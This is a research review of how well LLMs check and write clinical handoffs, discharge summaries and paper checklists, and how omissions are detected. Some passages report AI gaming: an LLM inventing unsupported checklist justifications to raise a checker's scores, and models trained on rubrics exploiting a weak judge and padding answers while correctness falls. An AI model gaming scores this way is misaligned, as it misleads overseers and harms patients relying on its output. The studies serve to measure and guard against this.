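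All of these scores come from synthetic notes, which limits what they show about real ones. The same generator wrote the training and test notes, so the trained models may have learned its typical phrasing. The word-count model's score is some evidence of this, because that model has no medical knowledge and ignores word order, yet it came within 0.034 of BioClinicalBERT. Nurses on a real ward abbreviate, refer to things the listener already knows and leave things out for reasons that no prompt specified. The scheme also fixed in advance which items each synthetic note required, whereas clinicians on a ward may disagree about that.

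The large gap between the trained and the prompted model may not hold for other tasks either. In another of Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies, which sorted messages from patients after a caesarean by urgency, a prompted GPT-4o-mini did as well as a trained model. GPT-4o-mini had also written those messages, which may have helped it. Only one of the thirteen case studies, on questions about medicines, measured its results on text by real patients. Apartsin and Aperstein call tests on authentic communication decisive.

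### Better papers or better answers?

Authors who know that software will check their work can improve the work or just what the software reads. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to append a checklist of 15 questions to each paper, answering each with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4. It compared each answer and justification with the paper and suggested improvements, but reviewers never saw its output.

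Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant. Of the 63 people who filled in surveys before and after using it, about 70% found it useful and about as many planned to change something. The most common problem authors described was inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses), often requests for information that was already in the paper. In another 14 responses, authors complained that the assistant was too strict.

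They had a point, because the assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them. The LLMs in the CONSORT and PRISMA studies mostly erred by flagging too little. Their prompts asked for a verdict, while the NeurIPS prompt asked for suggestions, and a model can nearly always suggest something. If almost every answer is flagged, authors can learn very little from the flags about where the real gaps are.

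In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. Justifications changed in 39 of these pairs, and at least one answer changed in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, so they don't know how often the manuscripts improved. Their survey suggests that manuscripts improved less often than justifications changed. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing resources. A justification that directs reviewers to the right section has some value, but it doesn't add anything to the paper.

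To test deliberate gaming, Goldberg and colleagues then had another LLM rewrite the justifications to get higher scores from the assistant, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained claims with no basis in the paper, and the assistant accepted them even though it had the full text. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones might catch more of these claims. But any checker that reads the author's own account of compliance alongside the paper can be misled in the same way.

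A journal can reduce this risk by giving the software only the manuscript and requiring it to quote the passage that satisfies each item. Any false claim would then have to appear in the paper itself, where readers could hold the authors accountable for it.

### What a checker can certify

A journal that wants to certify an item as present needs to know how often the software is right when it labels something "reported". Across all items in the 120 rehabilitation reviews, Qwen3-Max's "reported" labels were right about 76% of the time. For certainty of the evidence, 42 of 44 were right (95%), which is good enough for most purposes. For the outcomes in item 10a, the model labelled all 120 reviews "reported" but only 52 (43%) met the item, so a certificate based on that label would be worthless.

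He and colleagues suggest that software could clear the well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the rest. Kataoka and colleagues similarly suggest using models with high sensitivity for a first screen. In their study, however, sensitivity measures how often a model recognises items that are reported, and the models that score highest on it miss the most omissions. Editors who checked only the flagged items would not see the ten or so missing items that Qwen3-Max marks as reported in an average review. It would be safer to let the software clear only the items whose absence it has reliably detected in similar papers, and to have a person check the others. The journal would need to retest the software whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the version of the checklist. The newest model in any of the CONSORT or PRISMA studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current systems may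 do better, but a journal would have to measure that for itself.

There is much less evidence on adequacy. Laï-king and Paroubek merged inadequate items with missing ones, as He and colleagues did, and Kataoka and colleagues rated items only as yes or no. Tsybulnik and colleagues had the models award half points for partial reporting but had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores. None of these studies shows whether software can tell an inadequate passage from an adequate one.

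Software that reads only the text also can't tell whether a statement is true. This matters more when an LLM has written the text, because it can produce a plausible sentence for every item on a list, including for steps nobody carried out. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (2026) used OpenAI's o1 model to grade AI-written meta-analyses against the expanded PRISMA checklist, one section of the manuscript at a time. A high grade from such a judge would mean the expected sentences were there. An editor would have to ask for the search records to find out whether anyone had searched the databases named in the methods section.

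## What AI-written handoffs and clinical summaries leave out

When an LLM fills in a hospital's handoff form, missing information may no longer show up as a blank, because the model can write a plausible line under every heading. In most studies comparing AI-written clinical summaries with physicians' own, the AI summaries were less complete. Reviewers also tended to find more omissions than hallucinations (statements the model made up). Two teams tested handoffs written to a fixed template, and these also left out important facts.

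### A form filled in by rules and a model

In April 2023, a Weill Cornell hospital in New York introduced a compulsory form for handing emergency patients over to a ward. Informal checks three and six months later showed that some doctors filled it in much more completely than others. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts the same form. Fixed rules copy laboratory tests, vital signs, medications, consultation requests and radiologists' conclusions from the record. A version of Meta's LLM Llama 2 writes the history of the illness, possible diagnoses, immediate plan, events in the department and disposition.

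Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a smaller model first picked out the sentences most likely to belong in a handoff. That selection could leave out a fact before the text reached Llama 2.

The team trained the system on 1,500 patients' records and handoff notes, after about 200 hours of correcting the notes. Three emergency physicians then rated the AI-written note and the physician's note for each of 50 other patients on scales from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.00 for the AI notes and 4.16 for the physicians' notes. The individual ratings in the same article give averages of 3.89 and 4.21, so the true gap may be twice as large.

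The worst notes matter more than the averages. The raters also scored how dangerous each fault would be if nobody edited the note, from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk). In 13 of the 150 ratings of AI notes (8.7%), they gave the missing information a 2, which Hartman and colleagues describe as a potentially significant risk. No physician's note got that score for missing information. Three people rated each note, so the 13 ratings could come from anywhere between five and 13 notes, or 10% to 26% of the patients. Faulty logic got a 2 in another 11 ratings. Hallucinations were rare, and the raters thought none posed more than a mild risk.

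Automated scores gave the opposite ranking. ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference text, was 0.322 for the AI notes and 0.088 for the physicians' notes. The reference texts came from the same round of corrections as the training notes, so the model had learned their phrasing, while the physicians had used shorthand.

The AI notes also scored higher for faithfulness to the source notes (0.691, compared with 0.456). Hartman and colleagues point out that physicians often add things they know that aren't in those notes. Mrs Haller's refusal of a breathing tube could be an example. If the nurse told Dr Weiss about it but didn't write it down, a model working from the record can't include it, whatever the template. Mentioning it would even lower Dr Weiss's faithfulness score.

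Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a vendor of such software, and the three raters had helped to design the rules and correct the training notes. Both facts would be more likely to favour the AI notes than the physicians', which makes the finding on omissions more credible. A bigger limitation is that the team used a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, because the hospital required patients' data to stay on its own computers. Its omission rate is weak evidence of how much a current model would leave out.

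### GPT-4 and the I-PASS headings

The other test of templated handoffs used I-PASS itself. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), Genes, Simon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write handoffs to the ward in that format for 50 patients between February and April 2024. Emergency clinicians at NYU Langone Health assessed the handoffs during their shifts. Their median scores for quality and usefulness were both 4 out of 5, and they raised safety concerns about three of the 50 cases (6%).

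The clinicians pointed out missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details six times. They disagreed eight times with how the summary described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests so far. The first I-PASS slot records stability. If GPT-4 writes "stable" there when the emergency doctor would have said "watcher", the slot is filled, but the ward would be better off with a blank, because staff would at least be prompted to ask about it.

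I-PASS has no separate slot for medications, whereas the Weill Cornell form has one that a rule fills from the record. Copying by rule should keep a recorded drug from being left out, but it doesn't identify which drug matters that night. A copied list of twelve medicines might include Mrs Haller's levofloxacin with no warning that the drug is a problem when potassium is low.

The 6% may be too low, because the people who judged the summaries were on the sending side, and the interns in Chicago showed that senders can badly misjudge what a receiver has understood. Genes and colleagues recommend asking the recipients next.

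### What goes missing from free summaries

Most AI summaries that researchers have checked for omissions were written without a handoff template. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the clinician's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. None of the patients were admitted to a ward. The researchers asked for a discharge summary and told the model not to add anything, but they didn't list what the summary had to contain. Two emergency residents then compared each summary with the note.

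Of the summaries, 47% left out something clinically relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Only a third had no errors. The hallucination rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled gaps left by removing identifying details from the notes.

The omissions were mostly specific findings:

- physical examination, in 20% of the summaries: for example, a cut on the left side, a heart murmur, or sleepiness and an unsteady gait
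- history of the complaint, in 10%: for example, concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol)
- results of scans, which in one case were all missing

A template with the heading "physical examination" would probably not have revealed that the summary omitted the murmur, because a summary can report other findings under that heading. The same applies to "patient summary" in I-PASS.

An emergency physician scored each error for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so most had little potential for harm. Two omissions scored 4, "potential for permanent harm". The missing details were the activation of the emergency stroke response and a measurement of the patient's eye pressure. The worst error was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 filled a gap in the note by attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was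 migraine.

Longer summaries weren't necessarily more complete. GPT-4 reduced notes of about 800 words to 235. The older GPT-3.5 wrote longer summaries, at about 370 words, but Williams and colleagues found omissions in 50% of them.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a summary tool built into Epic's widely used record system. Ten physicians in San Diego tried it on recent patients' records in August and September 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and found 46 mentions of missing information and five of hallucinated or erroneous information.

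These numbers aren't error rates, because nobody checked every summary against its source and one summary could attract several comments. The true gap between omissions and hallucinations could be even wider, since a missing fact, unlike a hallucinated one, gives the reader no sentence to check against the notes. But a physician may also call something "missing" that a colleague in another specialty would rather leave out. Kahl and colleagues attribute some of the omissions to the tool's use of the same prompt for emergency and primary care doctors.

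One physician wrote that a summary left out tests for a kidney transplant, although they were in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Another 27 comments were about technical limits, a different cause of omissions. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens including its own output, and for one patient that left room for just two notes. Newer models can take in far more text, so omissions caused by this limit should become rarer. A larger limit would not have prevented the transplant omission, because the model already had that note.

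In another error, according to the physician's comment, the cardiologist had called the narrowing of a heart valve severe, but it was listed as moderate in the summary. Kahl and colleagues describe the error the other way round in their discussion. The comment is closer to the source, and its version of the error is more dangerous, because a doctor who reads "moderate" may put off treatment the patient needs.

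### Do physicians leave out less?

Physicians also leave things out, as the Geneva simulation showed, so an AI summary needs to be compared with what a physician would have written. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares narratives by GPT-4 Turbo with those by the patients' own doctors for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two physicians rated the narratives without knowing which were AI-written. They liked both kinds about equally and found the AI narratives more concise but less comprehensive. The AI narratives averaged 1.75 omissions, compared with 0.86 for the physicians' narratives, while hallucinations were about as common in both.

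*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar trade-off for 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

| Study | Completeness of AI text | Completeness of physicians' text |
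|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues, 50 emergency handoffs | 4.00 (mean) | 4.16 (mean) |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 100 stays | 3.72 (mean) | 4.13 (mean) |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, 292 stays | 4.50 (median) | 5.00 (median) |

All three used five-point scales, on which a half-point gap may mean one trivial omission or one serious one. In the San Francisco study of hospital stays, the AI narratives had many more omissions than the physicians' narratives, but similar numbers of errors that scored 4 or more for potential harm (six in the AI narratives and five in the physicians').

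*Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study at NYU Langone, had a different result. It compared AI-written and physician-written accounts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The AI accounts were about as complete as the physicians' or more so, but they contained more hallucinations. The paper notes that artificial time limits may have influenced the results. A hurried physician will probably leave out more.

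The NYU team also decided what a good hospital course should look like before writing the prompt. Dr Small, a member of the team, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that they found no agreed definition in the literature and spent the first weeks working one out with hospitalists. This may be why the model left out less, but the team would have had to test a prompt written without the definition to find out.

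In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated primary care records above those by other clinicians in 25 of 70 cases. One reason was that the AI summaries in those cases didn't omit important information, while some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail.

Physicians often leave out the same things that AI drafts do. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in an audit of 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes for the same patients by hand, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes lacked the same item as the draft. According to the study, this suggests that the items had low salience, meaning that a competent clinician would often not include them.

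That may be true, but frequent omission is weak evidence that a fact doesn't matter, as the missing contingency plans in Geneva showed. The overlap also casts doubt on human review, because a physician who wouldn't have thought of a fact is unlikely to notice that it's missing from the draft. Invented facts are easier to catch. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed the claim, while the least experienced left it in.

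### When "possible" becomes definite

A summary can include a diagnosis but omit the doubt about it. If an X-ray report reads "possible pneumonia" and the handoff reads "pneumonia", the receiving clinician may start treatment and stop looking for other causes. A check that only looks for the diagnosis would miss this omission, because the diagnosis appears in both.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens. They used software rules to find 9,184 statements in 1,200 hospital documents that linked a condition to a phrase such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible", "unclear" or "rule out". They sorted the phrases into five levels and asked three LLMs to write handoff summaries of the documents. In a second round, the prompt also told the models to rely only on the source and to keep hedged statements hedged.

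The last column of the table is the share of conditions the summary mentions multiplied by the share of those conditions that keep their original level.

| Model | Told to keep hedges? | Conditions mentioned | Of those, same level of certainty | Of those, stated as definite | All conditions that arrive with their certainty intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
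| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 68% | 63% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 62% | 63% | 24% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 59% | 56% | 29% | 33% |

Without the extra instruction, the models turned about two in five of the conditions they mentioned into definite statements. They rarely added doubt. A summary should leave out many of the conditions in a long document, so the low figures in the last column don't all represent harm. Dropping the certainty levels of conditions the models did mention is harder to justify.

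The method probably exaggerates that loss, though. The benchmark contains each condition only once per document, and none of its five levels stands for a condition that is definitely present. Suppose a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on the first day and a test confirms it on the third. The benchmark then lists the pneumonia as possible, and a summary that correctly calls it pneumonia counts as a distortion. The rules also produced errors. Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the statements and judged 82% of them correct.

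Even so, the instruction to keep hedges reduced the share of definite statements by 9 to 17 percentage points, so a good part of the loss was avoidable. The models also seem better at identifying uncertainty than at preserving it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the certainty of single sentences, it chose the right level 78% of the time. They suspect that brevity and fluency take priority when a model generates a summary.

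BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was about 82% in every condition, so it didn't reflect the loss of uncertainty. A hospital that relied on such a score could approve a summary tool that regularly makes diagnoses sound more certain than they are. All three models date from 2025 and are smaller than their makers' best models, so larger or newer ones may do better.

Losing the team's doubt matters especially in I-PASS, which has no separate slot for uncertainty. For the man recovering from septic shock, an LLM could put "fluid depletion" in the patient summary and a correct plan under contingencies without telling the night doctor that the day team was unsure about the cause. Du and colleagues tested an instruction about wording, but a separate slot for open questions might work better because the model would have to write down what the team doesn't know.

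### What the templates did and did not prevent

No study appears to have given one model the same patients' records with and without a handoff template and compared what it left out. Hartman et al. and Genes et al. tested only templated output, while Williams et al. tested only summaries written without a template. Comparing omission rates across these studies can't isolate the template's effect, because the models, patients and raters all differed.

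The nearest thing to a comparison is *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, a study of letters for patients. GPT-4o rewrote 20 cardiology summaries in plain language, once from the whole text and once segment by segment. Medical experts agreed that the whole-text versions were complete in 78% of ratings and correct in 85%. For the segmented versions, the figures were 92% and 80%.

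Working in segments makes the model address every part of the source, much as a template makes it address every heading, so the gain in completeness is some evidence for templates. But the gain is based on 60 ratings per method and would be barely statistically significant even if every rating were independent. Segments also differ from a template because they came from the patient's own summary, while a handoff form has the same slots for every patient.

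Other teams have used templates or written guidance in their prompts without testing what happens when they remove them:

- Ellershaw and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a clinical guideline and one sample summary, and had it write 53 discharge summaries. According to *Synthetic4Health*, which describes their method, clinicians counted minor and severe omissions section by section. Severe omissions made up more than a third of all the errors, in spite of the guideline.
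- A team at Imperial College Healthcare in London built prompts from a template for two sections of the discharge summary. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* gives the size of its test set as nine hospital stays, too few to estimate how often anything goes missing.
- Hospitals in Taiwan have a separate prompt for each section of their nursing handover, which follows ISBAR. Nurses checked the drafts for completeness while the team developed the prompts, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*.

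The evidence so far suggests that a template can ensure an AI-written handoff has a plan and a medication list, and that rules for copying from the record can keep recorded drugs from being left off that list. The template doesn't ensure that the content is adequate, which still depends on the model. The plan may omit the decisive result, the severity grade may be wrong, or a suspected diagnosis may be presented as confirmed.

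A direct test would compare handoffs written with and without a template from the same record. This would be easier to do with LLMs than with clinicians, because an LLM can write the second version without remembering the first. Scorers should count the important facts that the template covers separately from those it doesn't, because the version written without the template might include more of the latter.

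### The SHIFT trial

The University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)* is a randomised trial of AI-drafted handoffs in daily use. About 90 hospitalists at two Philadelphia hospitals were to take part over 12 weeks. Half get a button that drafts the handoff for the colleague who takes over their patients at the end of a rotation of at least five days. They must review and edit the draft before sharing it. The others write their handoffs as usual.

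The main outcome is minutes spent on the handoff, taken from the software's logs. Logs are a sensible choice because doctors are poor judges of the time they save. In a study of AI discharge summaries reported by TechTarget, more than 65% of clinicians thought they had saved time, but the average saving was 2.9 minutes per summary and was not statistically significant.

SHIFT will provide much less evidence on omissions. The colleagues who receive the handoffs rate their quality, but only as an exploratory measure. The registered outcomes don't include a count of missing facts or any harm to patients. The doctors also know whether they have the button, and their colleagues may be able to guess from the style of the text. An end-of-rotation handoff gives the writer more time than a shift change, so a good result might not apply to shift changes.

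The University of Pennsylvania started the trial on 15 December 2025 and expected to have its main data by June 2026. The trial was still recruiting in April, and no results seem to have appeared by early October.

The trial could still provide evidence on omissions if the hospitals have stored both the drafts and the edited versions. Researchers could look at what doctors thought was missing and added, and sort these additions into facts that the form asks for and facts that it doesn't. They would undercount omissions, because a busy doctor may accept a draft with gaps. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a study of 384 discharges, gives missing details as the main remaining concern even when doctors review the drafts carefully. Researchers would have to check the patients' records to find the omissions that doctors missed.

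## Checking for important content that no template names

To find a missing fact for which the template has no slot, a checker has to estimate *M*, the facts that matter in the case, without starting from *T*, the template. Some researchers try to learn *M* from summaries that clinicians wrote. Others have physicians write a separate list of criteria for each case. A hospital can also leave room for a person to add what neither method would find.

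### Learning from what clinicians wrote in the past

Hospitals have years of summaries from before LLMs came into use, and each one shows what a clinician chose to keep from a long record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used 5,000 of them, from internal medicine patients at one large academic hospital, to build a detector for omissions. They worked with the part of each discharge summary that covers the hospital course. The method has four steps:

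1. Label: GPT-5-mini, an LLM, compares every sentence in the patient's notes with the clinician's summary. A sentence gets 0 if the summary doesn't reflect it, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states it directly. Of 2.9 million sentences, about 64% got a 0.
2. Train: a smaller language model learns to predict which sentences get a 1 or a 2 from their wording, their position in the notes and the sentences around them.
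3. Rank: for a new patient, this model scores every sentence in the notes, and the system keeps the top 100.
4. Compare: an LLM checks each of the 100 against the AI-written summary, using the same three labels. A sentence that gets a 0 is a candidate omission.

In words, the candidate omissions are the sentences that a clinician would most probably have included and that the AI summary lacks. In symbols:

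*O*(*B*) = TopK(*S*; *f*sal) ∩ {*s* in *S* : *f*cov(*s*, *B*) = 0}

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the notes and *B* is the AI-written summary. *f*sal is the predicted probability that a clinician would include a sentence, and *f*cov is the label from the fourth step. *K* is 100, so the LLM judges only 100 sentences however long the record is. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

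Two board-certified clinicians then reviewed candidates for 25 AI-written summaries. Each summary had ten candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a method that had GPT-5-mini score every sentence for importance.

| | OmitEHR | All-LLM method |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Candidates confirmed by both | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Confirmed omissions per summary, at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
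| Confirmed omissions per summary, both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) | 0.43 | 0.18 |

OmitEHR clearly did better, but the figure of 5.6 is less certain. Half of those omissions depend on one clinician's opinion, and a kappa of 0.43 means that the two clinicians often disagreed about what was worth including. The figure is also a count of sentences, and Lin and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two confirmed omissions may be the same missing fact in different words. Each candidate came with a short LLM-written explanation of its context, which could have made it seem more important. Both methods' candidates had these explanations, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

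The comparison also used only one small LLM and one prompt. GPT-5-mini ranked 300 clinician-labelled sentences about as well as OmitEHR did, and the two methods performed about equally well in the review when only the top candidate counted.

Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR misses, because clinicians would have to read whole records to find out. At about 580 sentences per patient, that wasn't feasible for Lin and colleagues. Only facts in the top 100 sentences reach the fourth step, and in a larger test those 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences labelled 1 or 2. A version trained only on directly stated content did better, capturing 79% of the sentences labelled 2.

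### Does the model also learn what clinicians habitually omit?

It probably does, because it learns what clinicians include, and they don't include everything that matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that clinicians never include a fact that doesn't matter. Then

P(included) = P(matters) × P(included, if it matters)

The model estimates the left side, but a reader wants the first factor on the right. For one patient in Geneva, only 27% of the handoffs gave the warning that the senior doctors wanted. A model trained on handoffs like these would score that warning at about 0.27, even if it certainly matters. A routine fact that has only an even chance of mattering, but that doctors always mention when it does, would score 0.5 and rank above the warning.

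Occasional lapses do much less damage. If one doctor in ten forgets to mention an allergy, the model still has nine summaries that include it, so it may well flag the allergy when the tenth doctor's AI draft leaves it out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. Their review couldn't measure the effect of these omissions because the clinicians judged only sentences the model had already ranked highly.

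Learning from readers instead of writers would be one way around the problem. Lin and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues that used hospital computer logs to see which notes clinicians opened before they wrote their own. For handoffs, a hospital could record what night doctors looked up or phoned about after the day team left. Those records would show what the handoffs lacked, at least when the night doctor knew something was missing.

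### A limit on missed omissions

OmitEHR fixes how many sentences it checks and leaves the share of missed omissions unknown. The system that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe does the reverse. An LLM rates each sentence in the source text five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. CARE flags the sentence if its average importance and its average lack of coverage both reach a threshold. For one document, the loss is

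share of omissions missed = |*O* \ *F*| / |*O*|

where *O* is the set of true omissions and *F* the set of flagged sentences. Bedi and colleagues choose the two thresholds together, on documents whose omissions another LLM has already labelled. The thresholds must keep the average loss at or below 15%, with 95% confidence, for new documents of the same kind.

The method met that target in all five of its test collections and found about 90% of the labelled omissions, but it also flagged a lot of text. It flagged between a quarter and a third of the source sentences for radiology reports and consultation transcripts, and 62% to 72% for three collections of long documents. In one of these, the hospital records averaged 359 sentences, and CARE flagged 236 of them. A doctor checking a summary would still have to read about two-thirds of the record, which wouldn't save much time.

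False alarms are only part of the reason. In another of the long collections, by a rough calculation, CARE flagged 71 of the 115 sentences in an average record, and about 50 of those 71 were omissions according to the labels. Nearly half of the record was therefore labeled as important content missing from the summary, but the summary was only about a seventh as long as the record and couldn't have held it all. For a night doctor, the labels would have to separate the few dangerous omissions from the many acceptable ones. Bedi and colleagues list weighting by severity as future work.

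The guarantee has two other limits. It applies to an average, and CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of the long documents. It also depends on the labels, which an LLM made using a human-written summary as a guide, so CARE can miss content that the summary's writer left out, much as OmitEHR does. When two clinicians labelled the same 15 consultations, CARE missed 7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's.

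Bedi and colleagues also tested the flags with three clinicians in 75 reviews of AI summaries. Without flags, the clinicians marked 50% of the omissions. With flags, 79% of the omissions were either flagged or marked by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer (about 11 minutes). The 79% counts every flagged omission as a success, whether or not the clinician acted on the flag. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be chance. An automated check found that the final, edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without flags. The study is therefore weak evidence that flags lead to better summaries.

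### Weighing a fact by what depends on it

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), an older system, assesses a missing fact by its consequences instead of by whether clinicians usually write it down. It used GPT-4 to extract the facts from a doctor-patient conversation and identify those missing from the summary. GPT-4 also listed up to ten possible diagnoses and sorted the facts by which diagnoses they supported or contradicted.

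Each missing fact gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical to the list of diagnoses, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. It also gets a second score, 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of facts that point to the same underlying process for a given diagnosis. If fever, chills and headache all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because the other two would still alert the reader. The system takes the higher of the two scores and adds up the results for all the missing facts:

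total penalty = sum over missing facts of max(importance, 1/*n*)

Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. This detail is normally trivial and would score 0.1. But if a doctor is considering *Listeria*, a foodborne infection, and nothing else in the conversation points to it, then *n* is 1 and the detail scores 1. Clinicians rarely record such food preferences, so a model trained on past summaries would probably rank this one near the bottom.

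Three doctors checked 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing from the summary and 89% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating and only had to change it if they disagreed.

The bigger weakness for handoffs is that Schumacher and colleagues measure a fact's importance only by its effect on the diagnosis. Mrs Haller's refusal of a breathing tube neither supports nor contradicts any diagnosis. It would probably score 0.1, the same as a patient's holiday in Vermont in one of their examples, although it should change what the night doctor does. A version for handoffs would have to measure importance by the decisions a fact could change overnight.

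### Criteria written for one case

A physician who knows a case can also write down what a good answer to it must contain. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria for that case). According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a point value, which is negative if it describes a fault, and a grader marks whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

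A rubric for Mrs Haller might have ten one-point criteria, including "says that she refuses a breathing tube". A handoff that omitted only the refusal would fill every I-PASS slot but score 90% on the rubric, and the marks would show what was missing. The required facts change with the patient, as critics of fixed templates want.

But whoever writes the rubric has to know about the refusal to include a criterion for it. If Dr Weiss had time to write that rubric, he could have put the refusal in the handoff. Rubrics are therefore more useful for testing an AI tool on past cases, before a hospital buys it, than for checking tonight's handoff. An LLM could write a rubric from the record in seconds, but it might leave out the same things as the draft. LLM-written rubrics are also unreliable enough that *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a method to repair their defects before they are used for training.

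Even rubrics written by physicians cover what an answer should contain better than what it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 76% of the weight in HealthBench rewards the presence of something, while 22.5% goes to criteria on correctness or on things to leave out. In their training rubrics, the figures were 90% and 9%. They point out that facts, disclaimers and formatting are easier to list than the ways an answer can mislead.

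### Do models trained on rubrics neglect what the rubrics leave out?

AI developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, an LLM judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric omits a quality, such as brevity, the scores don't reward it, and the model's answers may lose it during training.

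Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. They then had three leading LLMs compare answers from the medical model trained with the better judge to those from the untrained model. The three LLMs preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

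With a weaker judge in training, the model also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By the end of the medical training, the three leading LLMs unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met. The weak judge's most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A checker that accepts any mention of envelopes as allocation concealment makes the same error.

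*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, another small model. After training, the model's score on HealthBench's case-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the model never trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

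The paper attributes the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. In a test on 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised an answer's score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore make up for missing key advice with a few easy items.

Its remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose the criterion on Mrs Haller's refusal belongs to a group of three about what to do if she gets worse. A handoff that omits the refusal then loses three points instead of one, so it scores 70% instead of 90%. In the study, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score, while halving the maximum length of an answer recovered almost nothing. The full method, which also rewrites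 each group and names a condition under which the group fails, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

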